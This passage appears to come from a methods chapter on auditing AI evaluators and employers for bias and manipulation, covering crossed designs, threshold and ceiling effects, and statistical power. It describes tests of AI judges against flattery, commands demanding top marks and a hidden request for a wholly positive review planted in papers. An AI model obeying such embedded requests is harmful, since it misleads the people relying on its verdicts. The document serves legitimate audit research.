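The last comparison is the most informative one for a command, because an order can be given in any tone. With flattery, tone is a large part of the manipulation, so a placebo with the same tone would hide the effect.

In the October 2026 experiment on questions about images, whether persuasion appeared to work depended on the choice of comparison. The judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw persuasive arguments than when they saw the answers alone, but no more than when they saw ordinary explanations.

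### Separating the name from the wording

If researchers don't know which feature matters, they can vary the features independently. Keita and colleagues did this in their November 2026 study. They had first found that all five models, in both of the recruiter roles they were assigned, gave the male version of a résumé a higher average salary estimate, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent. However, the male and female versions of the study's 2,484 résumés differed in descriptive wording as well as in the identity header (name, honorific and pronouns).

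Their first checks suggested that wording was unimportant. Differences in the descriptive phrases explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in the gap, and the gap remained when both versions contained the same leadership phrase. But these checks mostly compared phrases coded for the same gender. They could not isolate the effect of replacing all the female-coded wording with male-coded wording, because the main study always changed the name at the same time.

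For 300 résumés, the researchers therefore added two crossed versions, one with a male header and female-coded wording and one with the reverse. Write Y(h, w) for the average salary estimate with header h and wording w, each either male (M) or female (F). Then:

- header effect = ½[Y(M, M) − Y(F, M) + Y(M, F) − Y(F, F)]
- wording effect = ½[Y(M, M) − Y(M, F) + Y(F, M) − Y(F, F)]

Adding the two effects cancels the crossed terms and leaves Y(M, M) − Y(F, F), the original gap. The table shows how the gap splits between the two effects for four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average estimate for the female versions.

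| Model | Header effect | Wording effect | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

GPT-4o-mini favored the male versions, but its header effect could be due to chance, so that effect doesn't show that it favored male names. When the models played a senior expert, only Llama showed a clear header effect.

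Keita and colleagues report that the header accounts for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. This range covers only the four combinations of model and role where the header effect was statistically significant, which tend to be those where it was large. Across all eight combinations, the header accounts for about 30 percent of the average gap and the wording for about 70 percent. Both figures are approximate because there were only 300 résumés.

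Researchers can use the same design to test manipulations. To find out whether an evaluator responds to a request for high marks or to its confident tone, they would write four additions: a confident request, a hesitant request, a confident sentence with no request, and a hesitant sentence with no request.

### When a model writes the test documents

Correspondence audits depend on versions that differ only where the researchers intended. Language models can produce thousands of test documents cheaply, but a model that rewrites a résumé to change the applicant's age may also improve the grammar or drop a skill, which would make one version look stronger than the other.

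Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, try to prevent this by working in two stages. A model first writes résumés without any sign of identity, then receives each one back with instructions to add identity details and leave the qualifications alone. To check that it has obeyed, they propose measuring how far each version's match with the job description moves from the original's:

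drift = |score of the new version − score of the original|

This check is circular because the score comes from the ranking system being audited. The drift will be large if the system penalizes older applicants, even though the qualifications are unchanged, and zero if the rewriting removes a skill that the system ignores. An independent check would need human readers or a different system.

Their example also changes several treatments at once. Eight of the nine altered versions differ from the neutral one in at least three respects, such as sex, age and distance from the workplace. The ninth differs in two, a disability and knowledge of English, and English is a qualification for many jobs.

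Yashwant and colleagues also advise against using models from the same family to write and score the documents, since a model may give higher scores to its own style. In a manipulation audit, the same model should write both the placebo and the manipulation, so that any such preference affects both equally. Researchers can also have the model write only the added sentences and insert them into the original document, which avoids rewriting the rest.

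A much simpler error misled Ballı (2026) in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*. Three AI judges chose between a correct and a false answer about a text. One of them, GLM-5.2, scored about 64 percent on 500 Turkish items with answers written by the model DeepSeek, and 96 percent on items from an English collection. The 32-point gap looked like a weakness in Turkish.

Further tests seemed to confirm the effect. It had already appeared in a sample of 50 items, and the larger sample made the estimate more precise. When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM's score rose to 100 percent, which suggested that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing. Ballı's explanation was that very short answers would most harm the judge with the weakest Turkish.

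The real cause was a setting that limited replies to five tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Five tokens are enough for a judge to answer A or B, but the same limit cut DeepSeek's false answers to about two words, while Gemini's were not limited. Ballı later read the items and found that 81 percent of the false answers began with a truncated pleasantry such as "of course", 12 percent repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. With the limit raised to 300 tokens, GLM scored 100 percent on 80 items.

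Repeating the experiment could not reveal the error, just as sending one pair of actors to more employers does not remove a difference between them. Comparing the texts directly can reveal many such errors. Ballı took 50 sentences, changed a number in 30 of them by a fixed rule and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged to represent failed edits. An automatic comparison with the originals identified all 20.

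For a manipulation audit, the equivalent check is to delete the inserted text from each version and confirm that the rest matches the base document character for character. Keita and colleagues ran a similar check on all 2,484 résumés. Auditors should apply it to the text the evaluator receives, because extraction software can drop the insertion, and a length limit can cut off the end of the longer version.

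An automatic comparison cannot tell whether the inserted sentences make sense, so somebody has to read a sample. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number of items n needed to find at least one with probability C is:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 99 percent confidence, this means reading 13 items if 30 percent are faulty and 44 if 10 percent are. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each condition, which would catch a failure as widespread as the five-token limit. But catching a fault that affects 5 percent of items would require reading 90, and such a fault could change an acceptance rate by up to 5 percentage points, as much as many manipulations do.

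The average-difference critique therefore applies to AI evaluators too, but auditors can do more about it. A program can list every character that differs between two documents, which nobody could do for the differences between two actors, and researchers can assign the wording, position and placebo at random. They still cannot directly observe what an evaluator infers from the added text. And if the verdict is a yes or a no, a difference in spread can create a false effect even when the averages are equal.

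## Thresholds and rating scales: false effects and hidden ones

Employers usually answer an application with a yes or a no, even when their opinion of it is more finely graded. Economists describe this with a cutoff rule, under which the employer estimates each applicant's productivity and invites everyone estimated to be above a fixed standard. In 1993, Heckman and Siegelman showed that under such a rule a correspondence audit can find discrimination where there is none, or miss real discrimination, even if researchers match the two groups perfectly on average. AI evaluators often apply cutoffs too. Their rating scales cause a related problem, because no submission can score above the top or below the bottom.

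### Equal averages, unequal pass rates

Let q be the quality that the researchers give to both applications and c the employer's cutoff. The employer also cares about traits that an application doesn't show, such as reliability. Suppose these unseen traits average zero in both groups and follow a normal curve, but vary more in one group than in the other. An applicant passes if quality and unseen traits together exceed the cutoff, so in a group with standard deviation σ:

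P(pass) = Φ((q − c)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The table gives the pass rates for standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the values Heckman uses in an example.

| Quality of the applications | Group with narrower spread (σ = 1) | Group with wider spread (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the cutoff | 15.9% | 25.2% |
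| At the cutoff | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the cutoff | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The two groups have the same average merit and face the same standard, but unseen traits vary more in the wider group. An applicant one unit below the cutoff passes only if those traits are unusually good, which is more common in the wider group. An applicant one unit above fails only if they are unusually bad, which is also more common in that group. An audit with weak applications would therefore find a gap of about 9 points in favor of the wider group, and an audit with strong applications would find the same gap against it.

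A difference in spread can also hide real discrimination. In a second example from Heckman, the employer holds the group with the wider spread to a standard 0.25 units higher. For applications one unit below the ordinary cutoff, that group's pass rate is Φ(−1.25/1.5), or 20.2 percent, which is still higher than the other group's 15.9 percent. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the employer favors the group held to the higher standard.

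Heckman used this argument to question three audits with live testers. In Washington, employers gave the job only to the white tester in 19.1 percent of 241 audits and only to the Black tester in 5.8 percent. In Chicago the figures were 9.6 and 4.5 percent of 197 audits, and in Denver 4.8 and 8.3 percent of 145. He argued that the pattern may simply reflect the quality level the researchers chose for their testers, which such studies rarely report. To confirm this possibility, researchers would have to know how the testers compared with the other applicants for those jobs and whether Black or white applicants varied more in their unseen traits, and Neumark doubts that anyone knows either.

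An employer who prefers a group because of its spread is arguably still treating equally qualified people differently, but Neumark distinguishes this from ordinary discrimination for two reasons. First, as far as he knows, the legal literature has not regarded it as discriminatory. Second, the resulting gap depends on the audit's design, because researchers set all their applications at about the same quality, while real applicants range from weak to strong. The gap may therefore not appear among real applicants, whereas a penalty for being Black would affect them too.

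### How Neumark's correction works

Neumark's remedy relies on the fact that visible qualifications affect outcomes less when unseen traits vary more. In the table above, raising quality from one unit below the cutoff to one unit above it adds 68 percentage points to the narrower group's pass rate but only about 50 to the wider group's.

Converting each pass rate back into the z value that produces it shows how this identifies the spread. The narrower group moves from −1.00 to +1.00, and the wider group from −0.67 to +0.67. The same improvement in quality therefore moves the narrower group by 2.00 and the wider group by 1.33, so the wider group's standard deviation is 1.5 times the narrower group's. Multiplying the wider group's z values by 1.5 gives −1.00 and +1.00, the same as the narrower group's, so there is no discrimination. If the employer had penalized the wider group, a gap would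 remain after this rescaling.

With real data, Neumark estimates the spread and the penalty together using a heteroskedastic probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes in which the spread can differ between groups. The model needs applications that vary in quality in ways that affect callbacks. Most correspondence audits lack this variation because their designers deliberately made all applicants equally qualified.

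The correction also assumes that a given qualification raises the employer's estimate equally for both groups. If employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same degree, researchers using the correction would mistake this for a wider spread. They can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications. A wider spread weakens the effect of every qualification by the same factor, so the ratio of the effects in the two groups should be the same for education, experience and skills. In simulations of one case that broke the assumption, the estimates still showed no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some, they had the right direction but the wrong size.

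Bertrand and Mullainathan sent both stronger and weaker résumés, so their data meet the requirement. The usual analysis, with controls for résumé details, gives a callback penalty of 3.0 percentage points for Black names. Neumark's corrected estimates range from 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the sample and controls. They imply that unseen traits vary 15 to 37 percent more for Black applicants and that the résumés were weak by employers' standards. Together, these would have made the original audit understate discrimination. But the difference in variation could be due to chance, and the correction raises the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4, so these data can't establish how much larger the true penalty is.

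### Ten studies re-examined

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to the ten earlier studies they could find with suitable data, six on jobs and four on rental housing. The table shows some of the job results. A negative number is a penalty for the named group, and a spread ratio above 1 means that group's unseen traits vary more than the comparison group's.

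| Group and country | Usual estimate (points) | Corrected estimate (points) | Standard error after correction | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish applicants, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
| Malay applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 10.8 | 0.11 |
| Middle Eastern applicants, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| Chinese applicants, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 4.6 | 1.46 |
| Pakistani applicants, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 7.8 | 0.97 |

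Before the correction, all 13 estimates for jobs showed significant discrimination. Afterwards only six did, counting Bertrand and Mullainathan's, which passed a looser standard of significance. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems.

The count of six overstates the collapse, however. Of the seven estimates that failed, four changed sign and one shrank by more than half. The other two, for Pakistani and Greek applicants in Canada, were at least as large as before but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Of the four reversals, only the Malaysian one is statistically significant, and it requires Malay applicants' unseen traits to vary a ninth as much as Chinese applicants'. A ratio that extreme may instead mean that employers weighed qualifications differently for the two groups, whereas the correction assumes they weighed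 them the same way.

All seven housing estimates survived, most almost unchanged. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, which an inquiry can convey, while an employer cares about many things an application leaves out. If so, the critique matters most where the decision-maker has to guess a lot.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator with a pass mark applies a cutoff rule, so the mathematics is the same, but the spread has different sources. In an audit of employers, the spread reflects beliefs about unseen traits and shows up in the results because firms differ. In a manipulation audit, both versions come from the same base document and share anything unusual about it, so a difference in spread has to come from the manipulation. The manipulation may make the evaluator less consistent between runs, or it may raise the scores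 of some documents and lower those of others.

The next table gives invented pass rates for documents at five quality levels. The scores of unchanged documents have a standard deviation of 1. The first manipulation adds 0.5 to every score. The second doesn't change the average score but affects documents unevenly, which raises the standard deviation to 1.5.

| Quality relative to the cutoff | Unchanged | Every score raised by 0.5 | Same average, wider spread |
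|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| +1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| +3 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.7% |

An auditor who used only documents one unit below the cutoff would find that both manipulations work and could not tell them apart. With documents one unit above it, the second manipulation would seem to backfire. Even the first manipulation, which affects every document equally, raises the pass rate by 19 points at the cutoff and by almost nothing three units away. Susceptibility measured as a change in pass rate therefore depends on document quality as well as on the evaluator and the manipulation.

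Neumark's reason for setting aside the effect of spread is weaker here. Applicants can't choose their race, so a gap that favors a group among weak applicants and hurts it among strong ones may roughly cancel out in the real world. Submitters, however, choose whether to manipulate. Someone with a weak paper has little to lose and will accept a manipulation with uneven effects, while someone with a strong paper will leave it out. The gain of 9 points for weak documents is then real, and few losses offset it. (Weaker résumés may also gain more places in a ranking, depending on the competition.) But it would be wrong to infer that the evaluator generally gives higher scores to manipulated documents.

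This protection against losses assumes that submitters know how strong their work is. If they don't, some strong submitters will manipulate and do worse as a result.

Neumark had to infer the spread from the effect of qualifications. Auditors of an AI evaluator can measure its run-to-run variability directly by resubmitting each version. If the evaluator returns scores, they can also compare how widely scores vary across the sample for manipulated and unchanged documents.

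The two sources of spread call for different defenses. An organization can reduce run-to-run variability by averaging several verdicts. If all the spread in the example came from this source, averaging four scores would halve the standard deviations. The pass rate for documents one unit below the cutoff would then fall from 15.9 to 2.3 percent for unchanged documents and from 25.2 to 9.1 percent for those with the second manipulation. Averaging would not remove the effect of a manipulation that reliably helps some documents and harms others.

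Neumark's assumption about qualifications is also harder to defend for manipulations, especially commands. An evaluator that obeys a demand for top marks stops responding to quality, so weak and strong documents pass at the same rate. The correction would then estimate an enormous spread in the evaluator's scores, although they have become completely predictable. The test of equal ratios would also miss a command that only halved the weight of every qualification. Scoring the same document repeatedly reveals the mistake, because an obedient evaluator gives nearly the same high score every time.

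### Scales with a top and a bottom

Many AI evaluators return a rating, which avoids the cutoff but introduces limits of its own. Suppose a reviewer scores papers from 1 to 10, and think of its underlying opinion as a number that can go beyond the scale. The recorded score is the nearest value the scale allows:

recorded score = 10 if the opinion is above 10, 1 if it is below 1, and otherwise the opinion itself

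In the invented example below, the manipulation raises the reviewer's opinion of each of the first three papers by 2 points. In the last row, it raises the opinion of one paper by 2 and lowers the opinion of another by 2.

| Paper | Opinion without → with | Recorded score without → with | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 5 → 7 | 5 → 7 | +2 |
| Strong | 9 → 11 | 9 → 10 | +1 |
| Outstanding | 11 → 13 | 10 → 10 | 0 |
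| Two strong papers, uneven response (averages) | 9 → 9 | 9 → 8.5 | −0.5 |

The top of the scale completely hides the effect on the outstanding paper. In the last row, it creates a false decrease because the scale records the whole 2-point loss but only 1 point of the gain. At the bottom of the scale, the same uneven response would produce a false increase.

The limit can also create a false difference between groups. Researchers often compare how much a treatment changes scores in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that papers from unknown authors score 5, papers from famous authors score 9, and the manipulation raises the reviewer's opinion of both by 2 points. If the scale stops at 10, the recorded scores rise by 2 points for unknown authors and only 1 point for famous ones, so the manipulation seems to work twice as well for unknown authors.

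In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested a hidden request for a wholly positive review on two papers that scored highly even without it. They chose papers that a machine learning conference had rejected, expecting visible weaknesses, and had GPT-4o review each one five times with and without the request. The papers averaged 8.3 and 8 out of 10 without it, and 8.7 and 8 with it. Collu and colleagues conclude that nobody could claim the request worked, since the model was going to be positive anyway. The scores don't show that the model resisted, either, because they had little room to rise. The text of the reviews is more informative, because the request also asked the model not to mention weaknesses and it still listed them for both papers.

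Choosing documents that humans had rejected thus did not guarantee low scores from the model. *Beyond the Name* had a similar problem. It used résumés that met only 80 to 90 percent of the desirable criteria for each job, to avoid a ceiling, but when asked whom to shortlist, most of the nine models advanced everybody, which left no disparity to find.

High acceptance rates also make evaluators difficult to compare. In Keuper's experiment, a favorable instruction raised GPT-5 nano's acceptance rate from 94 to 99 percent. Under the cutoff rule with equal spread, the same shift in opinion would raise an evaluator's acceptance rate from 50 to 78 percent. A small change near 100 percent can therefore reflect as much susceptibility as a large change near 50 percent, although fewer papers change status.

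The bottom of a scale can distort results as much as the top. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, had two AI judges score the same responses. Judge A often gave the lowest score, 0, to responses that kept a proper distance from the user. Judge B rarely used 0 and rated such responses neutral. As a result, responses in the control condition averaged 0.289 under Judge A but 1.207 under Judge B. Of 24 comparisons, the estimated treatment effect was negative in one under Judge A and in eight under Judge B. The sign of the effect differed between the judges in seven comparisons.

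*CoMPASS* attributes the disagreement to a floor effect. This explains why differences shrank, but probably not why some reversed. If a judge's only error is to record every low score as neutral, it can turn a difference between two responses into a tie but can't reverse it. Either the judges also disagreed in other ways, or the remaining differences were so small that random variation decided their sign. The judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), so *CoMPASS* relies on the ranking and treats the effect sizes as specific to Judge A.

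Auditors can test whether a ceiling explains a drop in scores near the top of a scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of whether an earlier score influences an AI judge, found that some scores fell. If the ceiling were responsible, the drops should be concentrated among answers already close to the maximum of 5. But across 160 combinations of model and task, distance from the maximum had almost no association with the size of the shift after adjustment for model and category. Scores also fell among the 60 combinations with starting averages between 3 and 4.5, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

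### Checking that the scale measures quality

Room on the scale is of little use if the evaluator can't tell good work from bad. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested this by having judges rate, from 1 to 5, answers known to be right or wrong. Judges without the correct answer rated right answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30 points.

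The more accurate judges also score right answers so close to the maximum that a manipulation could raise the average by at most 0.10 points, compared with 1.09 points for the judges without the correct answer. For wrong answers, a manipulation could raise the average by up to 3.40 points. Auditors who expect a manipulation to raise scores should therefore include plenty of poor work, where undeserved success also does the most harm.

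When the correct answers are known, researchers can also report an effect as a share of the gap between the scores a judge gives to right and wrong answers. If flattery raises the scores of wrong answers by 0.3 points, that is 19 percent of the gap for the less accurate judges but only 9 percent for the more accurate ones. Reporting effects this way makes it easier to compare judges that use the same scale differently.

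### Forced choices

Some evaluators compare two submissions and name the better one. If they can't call a tie, they have to choose even when they see no difference, and their choices don't show how large a preference was. Suppose an evaluator rates one group's résumé 0.1 points higher on a 100-point scale in 72 of 100 pairs, and 0.1 points lower in the other 28. The average difference is 0.044 points, which no employer would notice. But in a forced choice, the favored group wins 72 times and the other group 28, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.39.

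*Beyond the Name* found exactly this ratio when nine open models had to choose between applicants with minority and Anglo backgrounds. It disappeared once the models could declare ties, which seven of the nine did in at least 94 percent of comparisons. When the models scored résumés separately, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

In the forced choices, the models also mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they preferred fuller documents. The main comparison paired two versions of a résumé, only one of which had an extra section about activities and interests. Versions with a neutral section won 64.8 percent of the time, and versions with ethnic cues in the section won 58.8 to 63.4 percent. Since every kind of section won more often than not, the models were largely rewarding the presence of the section. Without placebo text,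 an audit of manipulation could mistake this preference for susceptibility.

The ratio of 0.39 is spurious as a measure of how differently the models evaluate the applicants. But if an employer uses a model to choose between two applicants and forbids ties, the imbalance will affect who gets the job, even if the model's preference is weak. The employer can avoid this by allowing ties and breaking them at random.

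Manipulation likewise may need very little influence to decide a forced choice between equal submissions. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, nearly all of the persuasive side's extra wins came from ties, which a forced choice would have hidden.

Rating scales can also force an evaluator to choose between scores it finds acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations, so a person or a model may consider more than one rating correct. If an evaluator would accept either a 3 or a 4 for an essay, flattery that moves its answer from 3 to 4 has not made it give a score it would otherwise have rejected. Auditors can check for this by asking the evaluator, without the flattery, for every rating it considers reasonable. A manipulation that moves the score outside that range is more serious than one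 that moves it within the range, although a submitter close to the pass mark benefits from either.

### Setting quality and reporting at the cutoff

All of these problems are easier to detect when the base documents vary in quality. Auditors can submit each document unchanged several times and choose some that usually fail, some that pass about half the time and some that usually pass. They should base this choice on the evaluator's pass rates, because human judgments may not match them. Neumark describes a similar trade-off for employers. Weak applicants get too few callbacks to measure a difference, while employers may suspect that overqualified applicants will get better offers elsewhere. An AI evaluator may not reject strong documents for that reason, but documents that always pass or always fail provide almost no information.

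For ratings, an ordinal model uses more of the data than a comparison of averages. It treats each step on the scale as a separate cutoff and doesn't assume that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. If x is 1 for manipulated documents and 0 for unchanged ones, then:

P(rating of k or higher) = Φ((q + gx − c_k)/σ_x)

Here g is the average shift in the evaluator's opinion, c_k is the cutoff for rating k, and σ_x is the spread of opinions, which may differ between the two versions. A scale with three or more ratings has at least two cutoffs, which can serve the same purpose as Neumark's quality levels. A manipulation that shifts every opinion upward moves documents across all the cutoffs in the same direction, while one that only widens the spread puts more documents at both ends of the scale. The model assumes that the manipulation changes opinions but not the cutoffs, and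 it can't separate the two effects if nearly every document already has the top rating.

For scales with many values, researchers can use a Tobit model, which treats a score at the maximum as "this much or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to people's answers to attitude questions, to check whether a ceiling had hidden the effect of personalized scenarios written by AI. In its second study, the scenarios raised the share of people giving the highest answer by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than those from comparing averages. In the first study, where the effects on attitudes were smaller, the Tobit model showed no sign that a ceiling was the reason. The usual Tobit model assumes equal spread in both conditions, so an uneven manipulation can distort its estimates, as it can a simple comparison of pass rates.

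Allowing ties removes false preferences, but too many ties leave no preferences to analyze. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's test conditions, every comparison ended in a tie, so they could not calculate the effect of list position for that condition. Auditors can count a tie as half a win for each side and report the share of ties separately. If almost all comparisons end in ties, scoring each item separately on a finer scale may reveal whether the evaluator has any preference.

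Whatever the model, the results should also include what happens at the cutoff the organization actually uses. General measures of quality can miss this. Sunkavalli found that the essay judges' correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges looked almost interchangeable even though some were much harsher than others. Subtracting 100 points from every essay doesn't affect a judge's correlation, but it changes how many students fail.

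The total effect at the cutoff also depends on how many real submissions lie at each quality level:

change in overall pass rate = sum over quality levels of (share of submissions at that level that use the manipulation) × (pass rate with it − pass rate without it)

Suppose that three-quarters of submissions lie one unit below the cutoff and the rest one unit above. If everyone uses the invented manipulation that only widens the spread of scores, the overall pass rate rises by just under 5 percentage points. If only those with weak submissions use it, the rate rises by 7 points, and every additional pass goes to a submission below the standard.

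## Sample size: what counts as an independent observation

Many manipulations change a pass rate by only a few percentage points. When an audit finds no effect of that size, either the manipulation didn't work or the audit was too small to detect the effect. The smallest effect an audit can detect depends on the number of pairs, how often the two versions in a pair get different verdicts, and whether the pairs are independent.

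### Three audits of employers

McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, counts only discordant pairs, in which one version succeeds and the other fails. A pair in which both succeed or both fail shows how demanding the decision-maker is, but not which version she prefers. If she has no preference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either version, and the test measures how unusual the observed split would be in that case.

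The table gives the counts from the three live-tester audits that Heckman questioned, along with the net difference and the McNemar statistic. A statistic above 3.84 indicates a significant preference.

| City | Audits | Both got the job | Only the white tester | Only the Black tester | Net difference (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 19 | 9 | +5.1 | 2.89 |
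| Washington | 241 | 40 | 46 | 14 | +13.3 | 16.02 |
| Denver | 145 | 23 | 7 | 12 | −3.4 | 0.84 |

Only Washington gives clear evidence of a preference. Chicago's split was 19 to 9, and 28 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven about 9 percent of the time.

The exact version of the test calculates such coin-toss probabilities directly. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared it with several alternatives and found it too cautious. They favor a "mid-p" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. This lowers Chicago's p-value from 0.087 to 0.061, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

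Heckman was skeptical of all three audits. He pointed out that in Chicago and Denver the two testers in a team got the same result about 86 percent of the time, and that in several teams the Black tester did better. He saw at most a slight preference for white applicants, and wrote that "only a zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in these data.

However, in most of the audits counted as equal treatment, neither tester got the job. This happened in 147 of the 197 Chicago audits. Such audits show that jobs were hard to get, but they aren't evidence that employers were indifferent to race. In Washington, at least one tester got the job in 100 audits. Employers chose both testers in 40 of them, only the white tester in 46, and only the Black tester in 14.

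### The smallest effect an audit would usually detect

Another reply to Heckman is that audits of this size could easily miss real discrimination. The standard error of the net difference, which measures its typical random error, is about √(discordant share / number of pairs). An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of estimates to get that far, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still. The sum of the two numbers gives the minimum detectable effect:

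minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(discordant share / number of pairs)

This comes to 7.5 percentage points in Chicago, 9.0 in Washington and 8.4 in Denver. Bertrand and Mullainathan later found a callback gap of 3.2 points. A true gap of that size would have reached significance in the Chicago audit only about one time in five. *Do Employers Walk the Talk After All* recommends checking null findings this way, using effects of a plausible size, and applies the check to a study of employers by Pager and Quillian.

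The audits in Chicago and Denver were too small to rule out discrimination by employers, but this is not evidence that employers there discriminated. A larger audit would not resolve Heckman's objection about thresholds, because it would reproduce the same false effect more precisely.

Small audits can also mislead when they find a significant effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* warns that a significant estimate from an underpowered study probably overstates the effect. Suppose a manipulation raises the pass rate by 2 points, and an auditor tests it on 400 documents with a discordant share of 8 percent. The standard error is 1.4 points, so only estimates of about 2.8 points or more are significant. The auditor will miss the effect about 70 percent of the time, and any significant estimate she does get will be larger than the true 2 points.

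Pairs that disagree at random add noise, so a larger discordant share raises the minimum detectable effect. In Gao and colleagues' audit of 24,024 pairs per model, Gemma-4-31B had a discordant share of 2 percent and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 points, while GPT-oss-120b had a discordant share of 12 percent and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.6 points.

Researchers can make this calculation before collecting any data. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat social groups equally, does so for a planned test of whether models refuse requests about one group more often than another. It assumes that 30 percent of 50 pairs will be discordant, for an expected 15 discordant pairs. The smallest split the test would reliably detect among those pairs is about 84 to 16 percent, a 20-point difference in refusal rates.

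### When to match

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2018), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, calculated how many employers an audit needs to detect a difference of 5 points with 90 percent power. If 15 percent of employers treat the two applicants differently, researchers need 603 employers. They need 1,035 if the share is 25 percent and 2,305 if it is 55 percent. (The chapter's text gives the last figure for 55 percent agreement, but the formula produces it for 55 percent disagreement.)

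Their own audit tested the effect of an arrest record on callbacks from 300 employers. Of these, 39 called back only the applicant without a record and 27 only the applicant with one. The net difference was 4 percentage points, but the smallest effect the audit could detect with 80 percent power was 7.6 points. To detect a 4-point difference with the same power, they would have needed almost 1,100 employers.

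Researchers can instead send each employer a single application and compare the two groups. Vuolo and colleagues recommend a matched design, in which each employer receives a pair of applications, if more than half of the pairs would get the same response to both applications, and an unmatched design if fewer would. But they found exceptions where an unmatched audit needed a smaller sample even though more than half of the pairs got matching responses.

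The exceptions arise because pairs can agree often by chance. If the two versions have success rates p₁ and p₂ and their verdicts are unrelated, the expected discordant share is:

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Matching increases precision only if paired verdicts disagree less often than unrelated verdicts would. In the arrest audit, the success rates were 33 and 29 percent, so unrelated verdicts would have disagreed 43 percent of the time. The matched verdicts disagreed 22 percent of the time, so matching roughly halved the number of applications needed. If both success rates were 10 percent, unrelated verdicts would disagree only 18 percent of the time. An audit with 20 percent disagreement would then be more precise without matching, even though 80 percent of its pairs agree.

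Matching will usually be much better for AI evaluators. If about half of all documents pass and the two versions of a document get different verdicts in 8 percent of pairs, an unmatched audit needs roughly six times as many verdicts as a matched one (0.50/0.08). The main practical argument against matching is that two similar applications may arouse suspicion, but this doesn't apply when the evaluator keeps no memory between requests.

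Vuolo and colleagues advise researchers to fill in several versions of the four-outcome table before the study, covering optimistic and pessimistic cases. They prefer to base the figures on a small pilot rather than on earlier studies. An auditor of an AI evaluator can run a pilot in minutes and should use new documents for the main audit.

### Repeated queries are not new documents

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which was not true of the actors. Ten of the 12 Denver audits that favored the Black tester came from a single team, which visited 53 employers. Without that team, the split is 7 to 2 in favor of the white testers. Perhaps the team's Black member was better at interviews than the white member. The team's 53 visits therefore provided much less information about race than visits by 53 different teams would have.

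Repeated queries to an AI evaluator cause the same problem. An auditor who submits 400 pairs of documents five times has 2,000 results, but if a manipulation works on a particular essay the first time, it will probably work again. Score each result as +1 if only the manipulated version passes, −1 if only the other version passes, and 0 if they get the same verdict. Let r be the correlation between the scores from two runs of the same pair. Then:

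effective number of pairs = (documents × repeats) / [1 + (repeats − 1) × r]

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With r = 0.9 it is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, so the 2,000 results are equivalent to about 435 independent pairs. The table shows how this affects the minimum detectable effect when the discordant share is 8 percent.

| Design | Effective number of pairs | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
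|---|---|---|
| 400 documents, once each | 400 | 4.0 |
| 400 documents, five times each, r = 0.9 | 435 | 3.8 |
| 400 documents, five times each, r = 0.2 | 1,111 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 documents, once each | 2,000 | 1.8 |

An auditor who treated the second design as 2,000 independent pairs would believe she could detect an effect of 1.8 points, when the smallest she could detect is 3.8. More repeats would barely help, because with r = 0.9 the effective number of pairs cannot exceed 400/0.9, or 444. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many results per item. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, estimates that 8,387 scores with a within-item correlation of 0.066 were equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

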